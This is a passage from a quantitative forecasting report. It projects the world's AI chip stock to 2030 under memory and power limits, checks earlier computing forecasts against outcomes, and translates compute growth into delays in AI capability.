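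In the memory scenario, two years of slow growth cut the 2030 stock to less than 40% of what chip makers could have supplied on trend, even though growth recovers fully in 2029. Running that stock would still take 233 GW, more than the central estimate for power. If only 200 GW were available, power would limit the 2030 stock to 720 million, as in the power scenario. A forecaster who is fairly sure about the power supply can therefore estimate the 2030 stock without settling the argument about memory. That argument matters more for 2028, when the stock is 178 million in one scenario and 256 million in the other.

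In the power scenario, chip makers could supply 345 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2028, but there would be no electricity for 89 million of them. Buyers would probably order fewer chips or replace old chips with new ones.

Changing one input at a time shows which assumptions matter in the memory and power scenarios:

| Change | Memory scenario (835 million) | Power scenario (720 million) |
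|---|---|---|
| Power capacity reaches only 100 GW | 360 million | 360 million |
| Power capacity reaches 400 GW | No change | 1.4 billion |
| Computing per watt grows 1.3x a year | 620 million | 500 million |
| Computing per watt grows 1.5x a year | No change | 1.0 billion |
| New computing grows 1.5x for one more year | 570 million | No change |
| Each H100-equivalent needed 1.2 kW in 2025, not 1.5 kW | No change | 900 million |

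In the memory scenario, doubling the power supply has no effect, but one more year of memory shortage reduces the stock by almost a third. Matsuoka reports that SK Hynix's leadership has warned the shortage could last until 2030, so an extra year is a serious possibility.

### Signs to watch

High rents for AI chips would not show which limit binds, because a shortage of either memory or power would raise them. Other signs differ:

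| Sign | Trend continues | Memory binds until 2028 | Power binds from 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in quarterly chip sales during 2027 | About 2.5x a year | About 1.5x a year | About 2.5x a year |
| HBM prices | Ease as output grows | Stay high until new plants open | Fall from 2028 as chip orders weaken |
| Delay between selling a chip and running it | One or two quarters | Short | Lengthens from 2028 |
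| Finished sites with power but no chips | Few | Many | Few |

Chip sales in 2027 will be the earliest useful sign, but figures for one company can mislead. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom's shipments of Google's chips doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents. Memory did not stop Google from expanding, but Google may have obtained HBM that other chip designers wanted.

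The power scenario would be harder to recognize in time. Its chip sales match the trend until the end of 2027, when it would be too late to start most power projects that could help before 2030. Better early evidence is whether companies go ahead with the data centers they plan to open in 2028 and 2029, scale them back, or lease existing capacity. Matsuoka recommends tracking those decisions because they reflect what the companies expect.

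A shortage of money would produce different signs. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. Further growth in spending would then depend more on lenders and investors. If they pulled back, orders for chips, memory and power would fall, and so would the price of renting chips. Falling rents together with idle power and unsold memory would mean that demand had become the binding limit, which none of the three scenarios assumes.

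## Checking the scenarios against earlier forecasts

Most of the low, central and high figures in the scenarios are judgments. Earlier forecasts of computing give some idea of how far off such judgments tend to be, and in which direction.

### The exascale study of 2008

In 2007 DARPA, the US military's research agency, asked a group of engineers whether computers could become 1,000 times more capable by 2015. For the largest computers, this meant an exascale machine, which does 10^18 operations per second. In *Exascale Computing*, Kogge (2009) asks whether such a machine could fit in 500 racks and run on 20 MW.

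The group, led by Peter Kogge of the University of Notre Dame, worked out three designs. The first used ordinary commercial processors, and the second used simpler low-power ones like those in IBM's Blue Gene. The engineers projected both along industry roadmaps. In the optimistic case, they assumed that the power of each memory and router chip would stay constant however much data it moved, and in the pessimistic case that it would rise in step with processor speed.

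The third design was drawn up from scratch, with 742 small cores per chip, 384 chips per rack and 583 racks. Even under what Kogge calls aggressive assumptions, it needed 67–68 MW. It had only 3.6 petabytes of memory, or 0.0036 bytes for each operation per second, compared with one byte under Amdahl's rule. Kogge expected the two evolutionary designs to reach exascale "at best 2020ish".

The group therefore concluded that the 20 MW target could not be met by 2015. *Extreme Scale Computing Studies* (Richards and Campbell, 2010) reprints the full study, which identifies four obstacles: power, memory, concurrency and reliability. Concurrency was a problem because programs might have to keep a billion separate threads busy, and reliability because a machine with so many parts would fail often. A companion study called the usual remedy, saving the program's state and restarting after a failure,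 "a non-starter".

The target date then slipped twice. The US Department of Energy aimed for 20 MW in 2018, according to *Exascale Research* (2011), and *Exascale Computing Technology Challenges* adds a cost limit of $200 million. By 2014, Villa, Johnson and colleagues at Nvidia put the date at 2020 and wrote that energy efficiency still had to improve more than 20-fold.

In June 2022, TOP500 (2022) ranked Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, as the first true exascale machine, at 1.1 exaFLOP/s. It drew 21.1 MW during the test and draws 29 MW at its peak, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD-Powered Frontier Supercomputer Breaks the Exascale Barrier, Now Fastest in the World*. It used 19 MW per exaFLOP/s in the test, so the builders met the power target, but seven years after DARPA's date. Frontier cost about $600 million, which was over the cost limit. Kogge's date of "2020ish" was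 only about two years early.

Slower growth in efficiency explains most of the delay. A 20-fold gain between 2014 and 2020 would have required efficiency to grow by a factor of 1.65 a year. Engineers reached that gain in 2022, so the actual factor was 1.45 a year. GPUs supplied most of the gain.

The study was right about memory capacity. Frontier has about 9 petabytes, still less than 0.01 bytes for each operation per second, and its users have had to work within that limit. Its memory bandwidth is higher than in the clean-sheet design because it uses HBM, which is stacked close to the processor, as Kogge had recommended. The companion study was too pessimistic about reliability. When Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, it reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. It saved its progress, restarted each time, and still spent more than 90% of the time on useful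 training.

### Electricity use by data centers

Forecasts of electricity use have been both too high and too low. In 2007 the US Environmental Protection Agency projected that American data centers' electricity use would rise from 61 TWh in 2006 to 125 TWh in 2011 if past trends continued. A later estimate for 2011 was 76 TWh, so the projection was 1.6 times the later estimate after five years, the same horizon as the worked example.

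The best-known overestimate is *On Global Electricity Usage of Communication Technology* (Andrae and Edler, 2015), which forecasts data centers' electricity use from 2010 to 2030. It multiplies data center traffic by the electricity used per unit of traffic, projecting both from their 2010 levels. Its three cases differ mainly in how fast electricity per unit of traffic falls. From 2022, all three assume a fall of only 5% a year, because Andrae and Edler expected Moore's law to end.

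| Case | Yearly fall in electricity per unit of traffic, to 2021 | 2010 | 2020 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 15% | 189 TWh | 345 TWh | 1,137 TWh |
| Expected | 10% | 196 TWh | 660 TWh | 2,967 TWh |
| Worst | 5% | 199 TWh | 1,200 TWh | 7,993 TWh |

Five years later, *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates* (Masanet et al., 2020) estimated data centers' electricity use by counting servers, drives and network equipment and adding up their consumption. Use rose just 6%, from 194 TWh in 2010 to 205 TWh in 2018, according to Koomey's summary of the paper, *Our article on changes in data center electricity use* (2020). Even the best case had put 2018 use at about 300 TWh.

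Andrae and Edler assumed that traffic would grow about 25% a year, but by Koomey's account it grew 11-fold in eight years, or 35% a year. They overestimated electricity use because they underestimated efficiency gains. Electricity per unit of traffic fell about 25% a year, much faster than in their best case. Operators ran more work on each machine, so they needed a fifth as many servers per workload, and the servers used a quarter as much energy for the same computing. Energy for cooling and other overhead also fell. Much of the efficiency gain came from putting idle machines to use, which a forecast based on Moore's law would miss.

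The 205 TWh figure is a model estimate, and not everyone accepts it. Hintemann and Hinterholzer, who also counted equipment, got 350 TWh for 2017. If they are right, electricity use was above the best case but well below the expected case.

In Andrae and Edler's worst case, all communication technology uses 51% of the world's electricity in 2030. They called this case "exorbitant" and thought economics would probably prevent it. They expected the outcome to lie between their best and expected cases, but readers still picked out the high numbers. Data Center Dynamics traced claims circulating in 2021 back to their paper and found that Andrae had already revised his predictions downward.

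Electricity use then started rising quickly. The IEA puts it at 415 TWh for 2024, about twice the 2018 estimate, and 485 TWh for 2025. Koomey had written that existing efficiency options could hold it roughly constant through the next doubling of computing demand after 2018, if industry and governments kept pushing for efficiency. Anyone who read this as a forecast of flat electricity use would have been badly wrong, but the claim was conditional and covered only one doubling.

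Even so, 485 TWh is below the best case of roughly 600 TWh for 2025. The IEA's central projection for 2030, 950 TWh, is also below the best case's 1,137 TWh. If AI grows faster than the IEA expects, the best case could turn out about right, but the cause would be a surge in AI spending that Andrae and Edler did not model.

### Two forecasts from 2022

Hobbhahn and Besiroglu (2022), in *Predicting GPU performance*, estimated when GPU performance would stop improving. Using data on 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, they found that transistor size and the number of cores explained nearly all the improvement. They assumed that transistors can't shrink below about the size of a silicon atom. Their model projects that progress will stop between 2027 and 2035, at 10^14 to 10^15 FLOP/s for 32-bit numbers.

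The forecast's window opens next year, so its date can't be checked yet. Progress at 32 bits has already slowed. Nvidia's H100 does about 6.7 × 10^13 FLOP/s and its B200 about 8 × 10^13, a gain of only 20% from more than twice as many transistors. The slowdown isn't due to transistor size. Nvidia used the extra transistors mainly for circuits that multiply shorter numbers, and 16-bit speed more than doubled between the two chips. The forecast may well prove right about 32-bit arithmetic, which AI developers now use very little. Its ceiling is for 32-bit numbers, so the H100 didn't reach it in the year the forecast came out, even though the chip does 10^15 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers.

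In *AI and Compute*, a paper from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, Lohn and Musser (2022) asked how long training compute could keep growing. OpenAI had found that the computing used in the largest training runs doubled every 3.4 months from 2012 to 2018, or 11.5x a year. Lohn and Musser calculated that, on this trend, a single training run would cost as much as the entire output of the US economy by about 2026. The limits they named were money, the supply of chips, and the difficulty of splitting one job across many processors. They expected the trend to last a few years at most and thought growth might already have begun to slow.

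Lohn and Musser were right that growth in computing would slow. From GPT-3 in 2020 to Grok 4 in 2025, the computing used in the largest training runs grew about 1,600-fold, or 4.4x a year. At 11.5x a year, it would have grown 200,000-fold. Limits on money slowed the growth, but 4.4x a year is still extremely fast, and developers kept it up by spending far more. Lohn and Musser also expected progress to depend more on better algorithms. Algorithms did improve, but computing remained a main source of progress too.

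### The AI 2027 supply model

Dean's April 2025 forecast is the closest match to the worked example because it projects the same quantity from nearly the same date. For 2025, it projects 9 million H100-sized chips with 1.22 times the H100's performance per unit area, or 11 million H100-equivalents.

The forecast of 1.65x annual growth in chip production is based on the supply of two scarce inputs, packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Production of each grew about 2.5-fold in 2024, but suppliers were planning for only about 1.6x a year. Dean expected them to beat those plans and double raw capacity each year. The model divides that growth factor of 2 by 1.2 because taller memory stacks and more complex packaging are harder to make and yield fewer good parts.

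The table compares the result with Epoch AI's later data. The 2026 estimates assume that additions grow 2.5x this year.

| | Dean, 2025 | Estimate, 2025 | Dean, 2026 | Estimate, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents added in the year | 11 million | 13 million | 25 million | 33 million |
| Stock at end of year | 18 million | 20 million | 40 million | 53 million |
| Power capacity | 15 GW | 24–30 GW | 29 GW | 45–56 GW |

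Dean's units are close enough to Epoch AI's to compare, because Dean adjusts for number length and the result for most chips is close to Epoch AI's 8-bit count. The stocks are less comparable. Dean starts 2025 with 8.5 million H100-equivalents, while Epoch AI's data imply about 6.7 million, partly because they leave out chips sold before 2022. Dean's higher starting point offsets some of the error in growth, so yearly additions are a fairer test than the totals.

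The forecast did well on that test but was too low. Dean expected additions to grow 2.2-fold in 2025, and they grew about 2.7-fold. If performance per unit area improved as Dean expected, chip production must have doubled, as if the 1.2 allowance for difficulty were unnecessary. Part of that growth relied on HBM that had previously gone to Chinese buyers, so that part can't be repeated. By the end of 2026, the stock will probably be about a third larger than forecast.

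The power figures differ by much more, with 15 GW from Dean and 30 GW from Epoch AI. Dean seems to have meant capacity, since he compares the forecast for 2027 with the total generating capacity of the US. If he meant average consumption, the two figures would match, provided that data centers draw half of their capacity. The chips alone are rated at about 12 GW, which leaves little of the 15 GW for servers, networking and cooling. Dean's figure therefore looks too low by a factor of 1.6 to 2. The chip count was nearly right, so the error comes from the overhead per chip.

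Dean also underestimated spending. He forecast AI data-center spending of $600 billion in 2026 and $1 trillion in 2027, but Epoch AI already puts yearly spending on AI chips and data centers close to $1 trillion. The two totals may not cover exactly the same items.

### Epoch AI's 2024 projection so far

Epoch AI's 2024 study projected training runs of 2 × 10^29 FLOP by 2030, so it can only be checked provisionally so far. Growth of 4x a year from GPT-4, at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in March 2023, gives 5 × 10^26 in mid-2025, which matches Grok 4. Reaching 2 × 10^29 by the end of 2030 would then require growth of 3x a year. The projection is on course as far as anyone outside the companies can tell, but developers have disclosed too little since mid-2025 for a more recent check.

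Epoch AI's power estimate is probably far too low. It projected that US AI capacity would grow from 3 GW at the end of 2023 to 30 GW in 2030, which implies about 6.5 GW at the end of 2025. If the US had two-thirds of the world's 30 GW at that point, its actual capacity was 20 GW and would pass the 2030 projection before the end of 2026. But EPRI's estimate of 5 GW in August 2025 would put the projection almost exactly on track. Epoch AI did call its range conservative.

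The study forecast that power would be the first limit, followed by chip manufacturing. So far the order has been the reverse, with packaging and then memory holding back production in 2025 and 2026. The study had listed both as current constraints but projected that manufacturers could expand the supply of both in time. Its ranking was for 2030, so it could still be right.

### Patterns in the errors

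These forecasters were good at identifying limits. The exascale engineers named power and memory, Lohn and Musser money, and Dean packaging and HBM, and all of these restricted growth. The forecasters were less accurate about when the limits would take effect and how much they would slow growth, and people often responded in ways the models left out. For example, chip designers switched to number formats with fewer bits, and data-center operators put idle servers to work.

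Some limits have not been overcome. The 2001 industry roadmap expected clock speeds to keep rising until 2016, but no workaround restored that growth. The combined speed of the TOP500 supercomputers also fell far below its earlier trend after 2013.

Forecasts were wrong about spending and demand more often than about the physics of chips. Efficiency per operation has improved at a fairly steady rate, and the 1.45x yearly gain that led to Frontier is close to the 1.4x in the worked example. The growth of AI budgets after 2022 surprised nearly everyone, and a fall could be just as surprising.

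Converting each error to a yearly rate makes forecasts of different lengths comparable. A negative number means the outcome was lower than the forecast.

| Forecast | Years | Outcome divided by forecast | Error per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock speed, 2001 roadmap | 15 | 0.14–0.2 | −10% to −12% |
| US data-center electricity, 2007 trend | 5 | 0.6 | −9% |
| World data-center electricity, Andrae and Edler's expected case | 15 | 0.36 | −7% |
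| Total TOP500 speed, 2013 trend | 11 | 0.05 | −23% |
| Yearly additions of AI computing, Dean | 2 | 1.3 | +15% |
| US power capacity for AI, Epoch AI 2024 | 2 | 0.9–3 | −6% to +75% |

An error of 10% a year compounds to a factor of 1.6 over five years, and an error of 20% a year to a factor of 2.5. The electricity section's range of 100 to 400 GW extends a factor of two either side of its central figure, equivalent to an error of 15% a year. Half of the forecasts in the table were clearly within that margin.

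Six rows are a very small, non-random sample, though. People remember forecasts that failed badly or concerned famous machines, so typical errors may be smaller. The sample also mixes conditional cases with plain extrapolations, and the TOP500 row is a hypothetical 2013 forecast, chosen because the trend broke. The last two rows come from the same spending boom and rely on Epoch AI's data, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than two. The last row also compares Epoch AI's forecast with Epoch AI's own estimates.

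### Revised ranges for 2030

This record justifies wider ranges for power and chip supply, and a small upward shift in their central figures.

| | Before | Revised |
|---|---|---|
| Power capacity | 100 / 200 / 400 GW | 100 / 250 / 500 GW |
| Computing per watt, growth per year | 1.3x / 1.4x / 1.5x | No change |
| Stock that chip makers supply (H100-equivalents) | 280 million / 850 million / 2.2 billion | 200 million / 1.0 billion / 3.0 billion |
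| Useful compute per H100-equivalent, relative to 2025 | 0.77 / 0.91 / 1.0 | No change |

The central power figure rises by a quarter because recent forecasts for AI have tended to be too low. This adds less than 5% a year to the growth rate. A bigger increase would put too much weight on a single boom. The low figure stays at 100 GW. The new central figure is 2.5 times the low figure, and the high figure is twice the central one. The range is narrower at the top because power projects have long lead times.

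For chips, the low figure now allows for weak demand. If yearly purchases stayed at their 2026 level, the stock would reach about 190 million at the end of 2030. The central figure now assumes that additions to the stock grow 2.1x a year instead of 2.0x. The high figure assumes that they keep growing 2.7x a year, as they did in 2025. The earlier forecasts provide no test of the allowance for slow links, so it is unchanged.

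At the central figures, chip makers could supply 1.0 billion H100-equivalents and 250 GW could run 900 million. The central forecast of the stock in use should be lower than 900 million, because both limits are uncertain and the smaller one determines the stock. A rough calculation gives a median of about 700 million, with an 80% range from 200 million to 1.7 billion. It assumes that each limit's range covers 80% of the possibilities and that the two limits have a correlation of 0.5, the figure Epoch AI used for power and chip production.

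The median is almost the same as the 720 million in the power scenario, because the upward shift in each limit raises it and taking the smaller limit lowers it by nearly as much. It implies growth of 2.0x a year from 2025, with a range of 1.6x to 2.4x. With the central allowance for slow links, 700 million H100-equivalents would do the useful work of about 640 million today. The chance of reaching the baseline of 2.0 billion is less than one in ten.

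## Using computing scenarios in forecasts of AI

At the revised median, the world would have 700 million H100-equivalents of AI computing at the end of 2030, about 35 times as much as at the end of 2025. To forecast AI from that figure, one also needs a rule that connects computing to what AI systems can do.

### Dating AI by when hardware matches the brain

An early rule was that AI would match people soon after affordable computers matched the brain. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, estimated the brain's speed from the retina. Robot-vision programs needed about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement. The retina makes about a million such detections ten times a second, equivalent to 10^9 instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec put its speed at 10^14 instructions per second. He estimated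 its memory at 10^14 bytes, allowing one byte for each of its 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells. He expected supercomputers to be powerful enough within a decade and machines costing about $1,000 to follow in the 2020s.

The forecast did well when measured in operations per second. In 2023, 10^14 16-bit operations per second cost about $3,000, a tenth of the price of an H100. If performance per dollar kept growing 1.49x a year, the price of that performance would have reached $1,000 in about 2026.

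Moravec's forecast for memory was inaccurate. He assumed that computers would have one byte of memory for each instruction per second, as in Amdahl's rule, but an H100 has less than a ten-thousandth of that. Holding 10^14 bytes takes 1,250 H100s, which cost about $38 million. Even if memory per dollar also improved 49% a year, the price would not fall to $1,000 until about 2049, although cheaper, slower memory would reach that price sooner.

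A third measure is communication, counted in traversed edges per second (TEPS), the rate at which signals cross the connections of a network. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, used it to compare brains and computers in *Brain performance in TEPS* (2015). The group multiplied the brain's number of synapses by the average firing rate of its nerve cells and estimated 1.8 × 10^13 to 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS. It chose this measure partly because signals between nerve cells are easier to count than the computations inside them.

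Sequoia, the fastest computer on the TEPS test in 2014, scored 2.3 × 10^13 TEPS on that test and about 1.7 × 10^16 FLOP/s on the TOP500 test. It was therefore equal to about 170 brains by Moravec's count of operations, but 0.04 to 1.3 brains by communication. AI Impacts expected brain-level communication to cost less than $100 an hour by sometime between 2022 and 2029.

Both methods also leave out the computation needed for learning. A brain that does 10^14 operations per second does about 10^23 in 30 years, while training Grok 4 took 5,000 times as many.

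### Four routes from computing to capability

Developers use computing to train models, test ideas and run finished systems, and different limits affect each use.

| Route | What more computing allows | Limits that matter most |
|---|---|---|
| Size of training runs | Larger models trained on more data | Power, links between sites, latency |
| Number of research experiments | More ideas tested, or tests at larger scale | Chip supply, total power |
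| Number of AI systems running at once | More work in parallel | Memory bandwidth and capacity, total power |
| Speed of each system | Long chains of steps finished sooner | Latency, bandwidth per chip, and heat, which limits how closely chips can be packed |

A power shortage reduces the first three because they use the same stock of chips, but the systems still running are as fast as before. Slow links between sites hardly affect experiments, since most experiments fit in one building.

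H100-equivalents also measure some routes better than others. According to the Russian news article *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*, Nvidia's Blackwell chips provided about 73% of the world's capacity to run AI agents in mid-2026 but only 50% of its peak operations.

How developers divide their computing is uncertain. Dean estimated that in 2024 OpenAI used 40% for training runs, 33% for serving customers, 20% for generating training data and 4% for experiments. He expected the leading company's share for experiments to reach 35% by the end of 2027. But Epoch AI later found that most of OpenAI's 2024 computing went to experiments. Some of the gap may come from different definitions of an experiment.

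### A million AI workers

In his forecast for the *AI 2027* scenario, Dean expects a leading company to be able to run about a million AI researchers by the end of 2027, each at 50 times human thinking speed, or 500 words a second. This would take 6% of the company's computing power, equal to about 1 million H100s. He based the calculation on memory bandwidth, which limits how fast chips generate text. He assumed a purpose-built chip with twice the H100's bandwidth per operation, so the 6% would provide the bandwidth of 2 million H100s.

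The same hardware can run many slow copies of a model or a few fast ones. In Dean's example, a model with 10 trillion weights takes up 5 TB of a chip's 17.8 TB of memory. After reserving some memory for other uses, he has 11 TB for stored context, enough for 440 copies. Generating one token for each copy means reading 16 TB, which the chip can do 45 times a second. A thousand chips could run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second each. If the company instead spread each model over ten chips and ran only ten copies on them, the thousand chips would run 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second each. Each copy would be 30 times as fast, but total output would fall to about a fifteenth.

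Dean's figures aren't fully consistent. His detailed table for the last quarter of 2027 has 600,000 copies each producing 430 tokens a second, which is at most about half as much text as his other figure of a million copies each producing 500 words a second.

Latency could also limit generation speed. His example model has 250 layers, each requiring four multiplications that take 4.5 µs apiece on an A100, so one copy could generate at most about 220 tokens a second. Using fewer layers, faster chips or speculative decoding could raise that limit.

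Slower growth in bandwidth would change the estimate much more. Dean expects the leading company's computing to grow 3.4x a year, or about 40-fold in the three years to the end of 2027. Suppose bandwidth would have grown equally fast, but its logarithmic growth rate is halved. It then grows 1.84x a year, or only 6.3-fold in three years, and the company ends 2027 with about a sixth of the bandwidth it would otherwise have had. That is enough for 160,000 copies at 50 times human speed, or a million at 8 times. Bandwidth would not reach the level originally expected for the end of 2027 until the end of 2030.

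The effect of the shortfall also depends on its cause. A company with too few chips has to run fewer copies of an AI model at a given speed. If its chips have enough memory but read it slowly, the company can run as many copies as planned, but each one is slower.

### How long developers can outgrow the industry

Dean's figure of 3.4x a year depends on the leading company taking a growing share of the world's chips. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15–20% of the AI computing in operation at the end of 2025. Together with xAI and the AI labs at Google and Meta, they probably had less than half. Much of the rest went to recommendation systems, smaller AI developers and models for images, biology and robotics.

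If the five started with 45% of the world total and kept growing a third faster than that total, they would use all of it before the end of 2028. In practice they would slow down before then, because Google and Meta won't shut off the systems that choose their advertisements. Once their share stopped rising, their growth would drop from about 4x a year to the baseline's 2.5x, which is a third slower on a logarithmic scale.

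Epoch AI does not expect progress to stop at that point. Companies that stopped raising their spending would still add chips every year, the chips would keep improving, and researchers could train new models with the same amount of computing.

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025) gives a different reason to expect a slowdown. Investors want to see returns before they pay for the next expansion, and larger expansions take longer. Buying tens of thousands of GPUs takes about half a year, while building a new chip factory takes four to five years. Epoch AI guessed that each tenfold increase in a developer's computing power adds about a year of lead time. If the existing trend continued, a developer would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but longer lead times would delay it to about 2035.

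This slowdown had not appeared by 2026. The article put the growth of OpenAI's computing at 2.2x a year, but according to Epoch AI's later data on chip users, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) argues that AI grew quickly by drawing on existing resources. Factories were making close to 100 million graphics chips a year before ChatGPT came out, and AI companies could take over that capacity. It predicts that some of these advantages will run out, but gives no date.

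Other forecasters expect AI progress to slow little, if at all. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from the research organization METR, predicts that limits on computing will slow AI agents only "somewhat", because developers will invest more in algorithms. It also predicts that AI will automate much of AI research once it can handle tasks that take people tens of hours. Dean expects chip production to slow after 2027 but AI progress to speed up enormously, so forecasters with similar expectations for hardware can reach different conclusions about AI.

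### From slower computing to later capability

METR measures AI agents by their time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that they complete with a given reliability. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a model of how this depends on computing. In the model, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms. Researchers improve algorithms by running experiments, so in the long run:

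- growth in algorithmic efficiency = (λ / β) × growth in experiment compute

Here λ measures how much extra experiments speed up research, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If training and experiments grow together, and each doubling of effective compute multiplies the time horizon by the same factor, the result is:

- growth in time horizon = c × growth in computing

Halving the growth rate of computing then halves the growth rate of the time horizon. Whitfill and colleagues estimated the constant c from OpenAI's record for 2018–2025, when computing and the time horizon grew at nearly the same rate.

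A test of part of the model used the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, each of which has language models of several sizes built with the same methods. On logarithmic scales, straight lines with a shared slope fitted the 30 data points well (R² of 0.91). The largest language models fell somewhat below the lines, though less so after adjusting for how much data each had trained on. Two families are limited evidence for a forecast that extends into the 2030s.

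The forecast uses OpenAI's spending projections, in which computing grows at close to its past rate until about 2028 and then slows. In this forecast, AI agents complete one-month tasks half the time in 2033, four years later than if the past trend continued. At 80% reliability, the delay for one-month tasks is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the growth they need comes after 2028. If extra computing brings diminishing returns, the delays get longer still, rising from two years to seven for one-week tasks at 50% reliability.

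The model leaves out the possibility that AI systems speed up research without more computing. It also assumes that the number of human researchers does not limit progress, but this assumption has little effect on the result. When Whitfill and colleagues included researchers, halving the growth of computing reduced time-horizon growth by 45% instead of 50%.

The dates are less certain than the delays, because the model starts from a time horizon that doubles every seven months, while METR estimated in *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) that the doubling time since 2024 was 89 days. On a faster trend, AI would pass more milestones before the slowdown began, and the slowdown would not delay those.

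A one-time loss of computing sets an AI developer back much less than slower growth does. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that American developers could give up a large share of their computing and lose less ground than people expect, because each step in capability takes several times as much computing as the last. In its model, a developer whose computing grows 4x a year would fall six months behind if it gave up half of that computing.

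### Better algorithms as an offset

Better algorithms let a developer get the same result with less computing. Whitfill and colleagues estimate from the growth of time horizons that algorithms improve about 3.5x a year, with a 95% interval of 1.9x to 37x. Their estimate is close to the roughly threefold gain in an earlier study of language models.

If growth in training compute fell from 4x to 2.5x a year, algorithms would have to improve 5.6x a year instead of 3.5x to make up for it. Both rates are well inside the interval, so we could not tell from current data whether algorithms were compensating.

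The main objection is that researchers need computing to find better algorithms. If computing grows more slowly, they can run fewer experiments, or only smaller ones, so algorithmic progress may slow along with hardware progress. Whitfill and colleagues include this effect in their model. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats experiments, training, the running of AI researchers, human labor and data as separate inputs, and a shortage of any of them can slow progress.

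### Can AI research speed itself up without more chips?

If AI systems take over AI research, better AI could find better algorithms, which would produce still better AI, with no new hardware. Researchers call this a software intelligence explosion. Tom Davidson examines whether a lack of computing would prevent it in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He uses a standard formula from economics:

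- speed of progress = (½ × compute^ρ + ½ × labor^ρ)^(1/ρ)

All three quantities equal 1 today. The parameter ρ determines how well labor can replace computing. When ρ is negative, progress with the same chips can never go faster than 2^(−1/ρ) times today's speed, no matter how many AI researchers are added.

| ρ | Maximum speed of progress, relative to today |
|---|---|
| −1 | 2x |
| −0.4 | 6x |
| −0.2 | 32x |
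| −0.1 | 1,024x |
| 0 | No maximum |

Epoch AI argued that an explosion would soon stall, citing a study of American manufacturing that implies a ρ of about −0.4. Davidson thinks a value between −0.2 and 0 is more likely for AI research. The manufacturing estimates cover small changes in the number of workers, not workers becoming smarter or thinking faster. AI researchers could also design better experiments, stop failing experiments early and test ideas on smaller models. More efficient algorithms also allow more experiments on the same chips, so the supply of experiments isn't fixed.

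Skeptics reply that the experiments that matter are those close in size to the largest models, and these need no less computing power as the models grow. Davidson answers that companies can run far fewer such experiments than they could ten years ago, because training runs have grown faster than the supply of chips, yet algorithms have kept improving. This is a good answer to the claim that large experiments are already the main limit, but it is less relevant to a future in which the number of researchers grows a millionfold without a matching rise in experiments.

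A comment on the Alignment Forum version, *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, criticizes the formula. If a company had today's computing but only one slow researcher, Bob, the formula would imply that billions of superintelligences could speed up his progress only by the same limited factor, which is absurd. The maximum speedup depends on whether companies today have too few researchers for their chips or too few chips for their researchers, and the formula assumes a balance.

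Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well labor and computing can replace each other. They collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek and looked at how each company's mix of researchers and computing changed as computing got cheaper relative to wages. Their measure, the elasticity of substitution, is above 1 if the two replace each other easily and near 0 if research needs them in fixed proportions. (It equals 1 / (1 − ρ), so Davidson's range is 0.83 to 1.)

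Counting all research computing gave an estimate of 2.58, while counting experiments the size of the largest models gave −0.10. Negative values are impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The first result makes an explosion plausible if research also produces progress fast enough to more than offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. The second result nearly rules it out. Computing got much cheaper, but training runs grew so fast that each large experiment became more expensive.

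The low estimate deserves less weight than the high one. Lacking data, Whitfill and Wu set research computing at a third of training computing for every company and year. This assumption fixes the number of large experiments, and they warn that it could make the estimate badly wrong. A few months later, Whitfill and colleagues assumed in a robustness check that training takes only a tenth of research and development computing, which would make computing for experiments nine times that for training. The high estimate is also weak evidence because it uses the same doubtful data.

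Davidson estimates a 10–40% chance of an intelligence explosion, which he defines as at least a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute within a year on existing hardware. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden measure the speed-up in years of AI progress at recent rates, including progress in both computing and algorithms. They estimate that an explosion would have about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten. If training compute grows 4x a year and algorithms improve 3.5x, Davidson's 100,000-fold increase equals about 4.4 years of progress, which is between the three- and ten-year thresholds. More recent theory has not settled the matter. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) studies when AI labor can replace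 human labor, but leaves out the computing used for training and experiments.

### The three scenarios in years

The rule from Whitfill and colleagues can turn the three scenarios for 2030 into delays. If the leading developers keep a constant share of the world's useful compute and divide it among uses in constant proportions, AI reaches a given capability when the world's useful compute reaches a given level. Comparing the scenarios therefore doesn't require a value for c.

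The calculation spreads the loss from slow links evenly over the years to 2030 and then holds it constant. It assumes that power capacity and efficiency keep growing at their 2030 rates after that year. In the power scenario, useful compute is 650 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2030 and then grows 1.63x a year, so it takes another 2.3 years to reach 2.0 billion.

| Date when capability arrives if the trend continues | Useful compute needed (H100-equivalents) | Delay if memory binds until 2028 | Delay if power binds from 2028 |
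|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2028 | 345 million | 1.0 years | 0.7 years |
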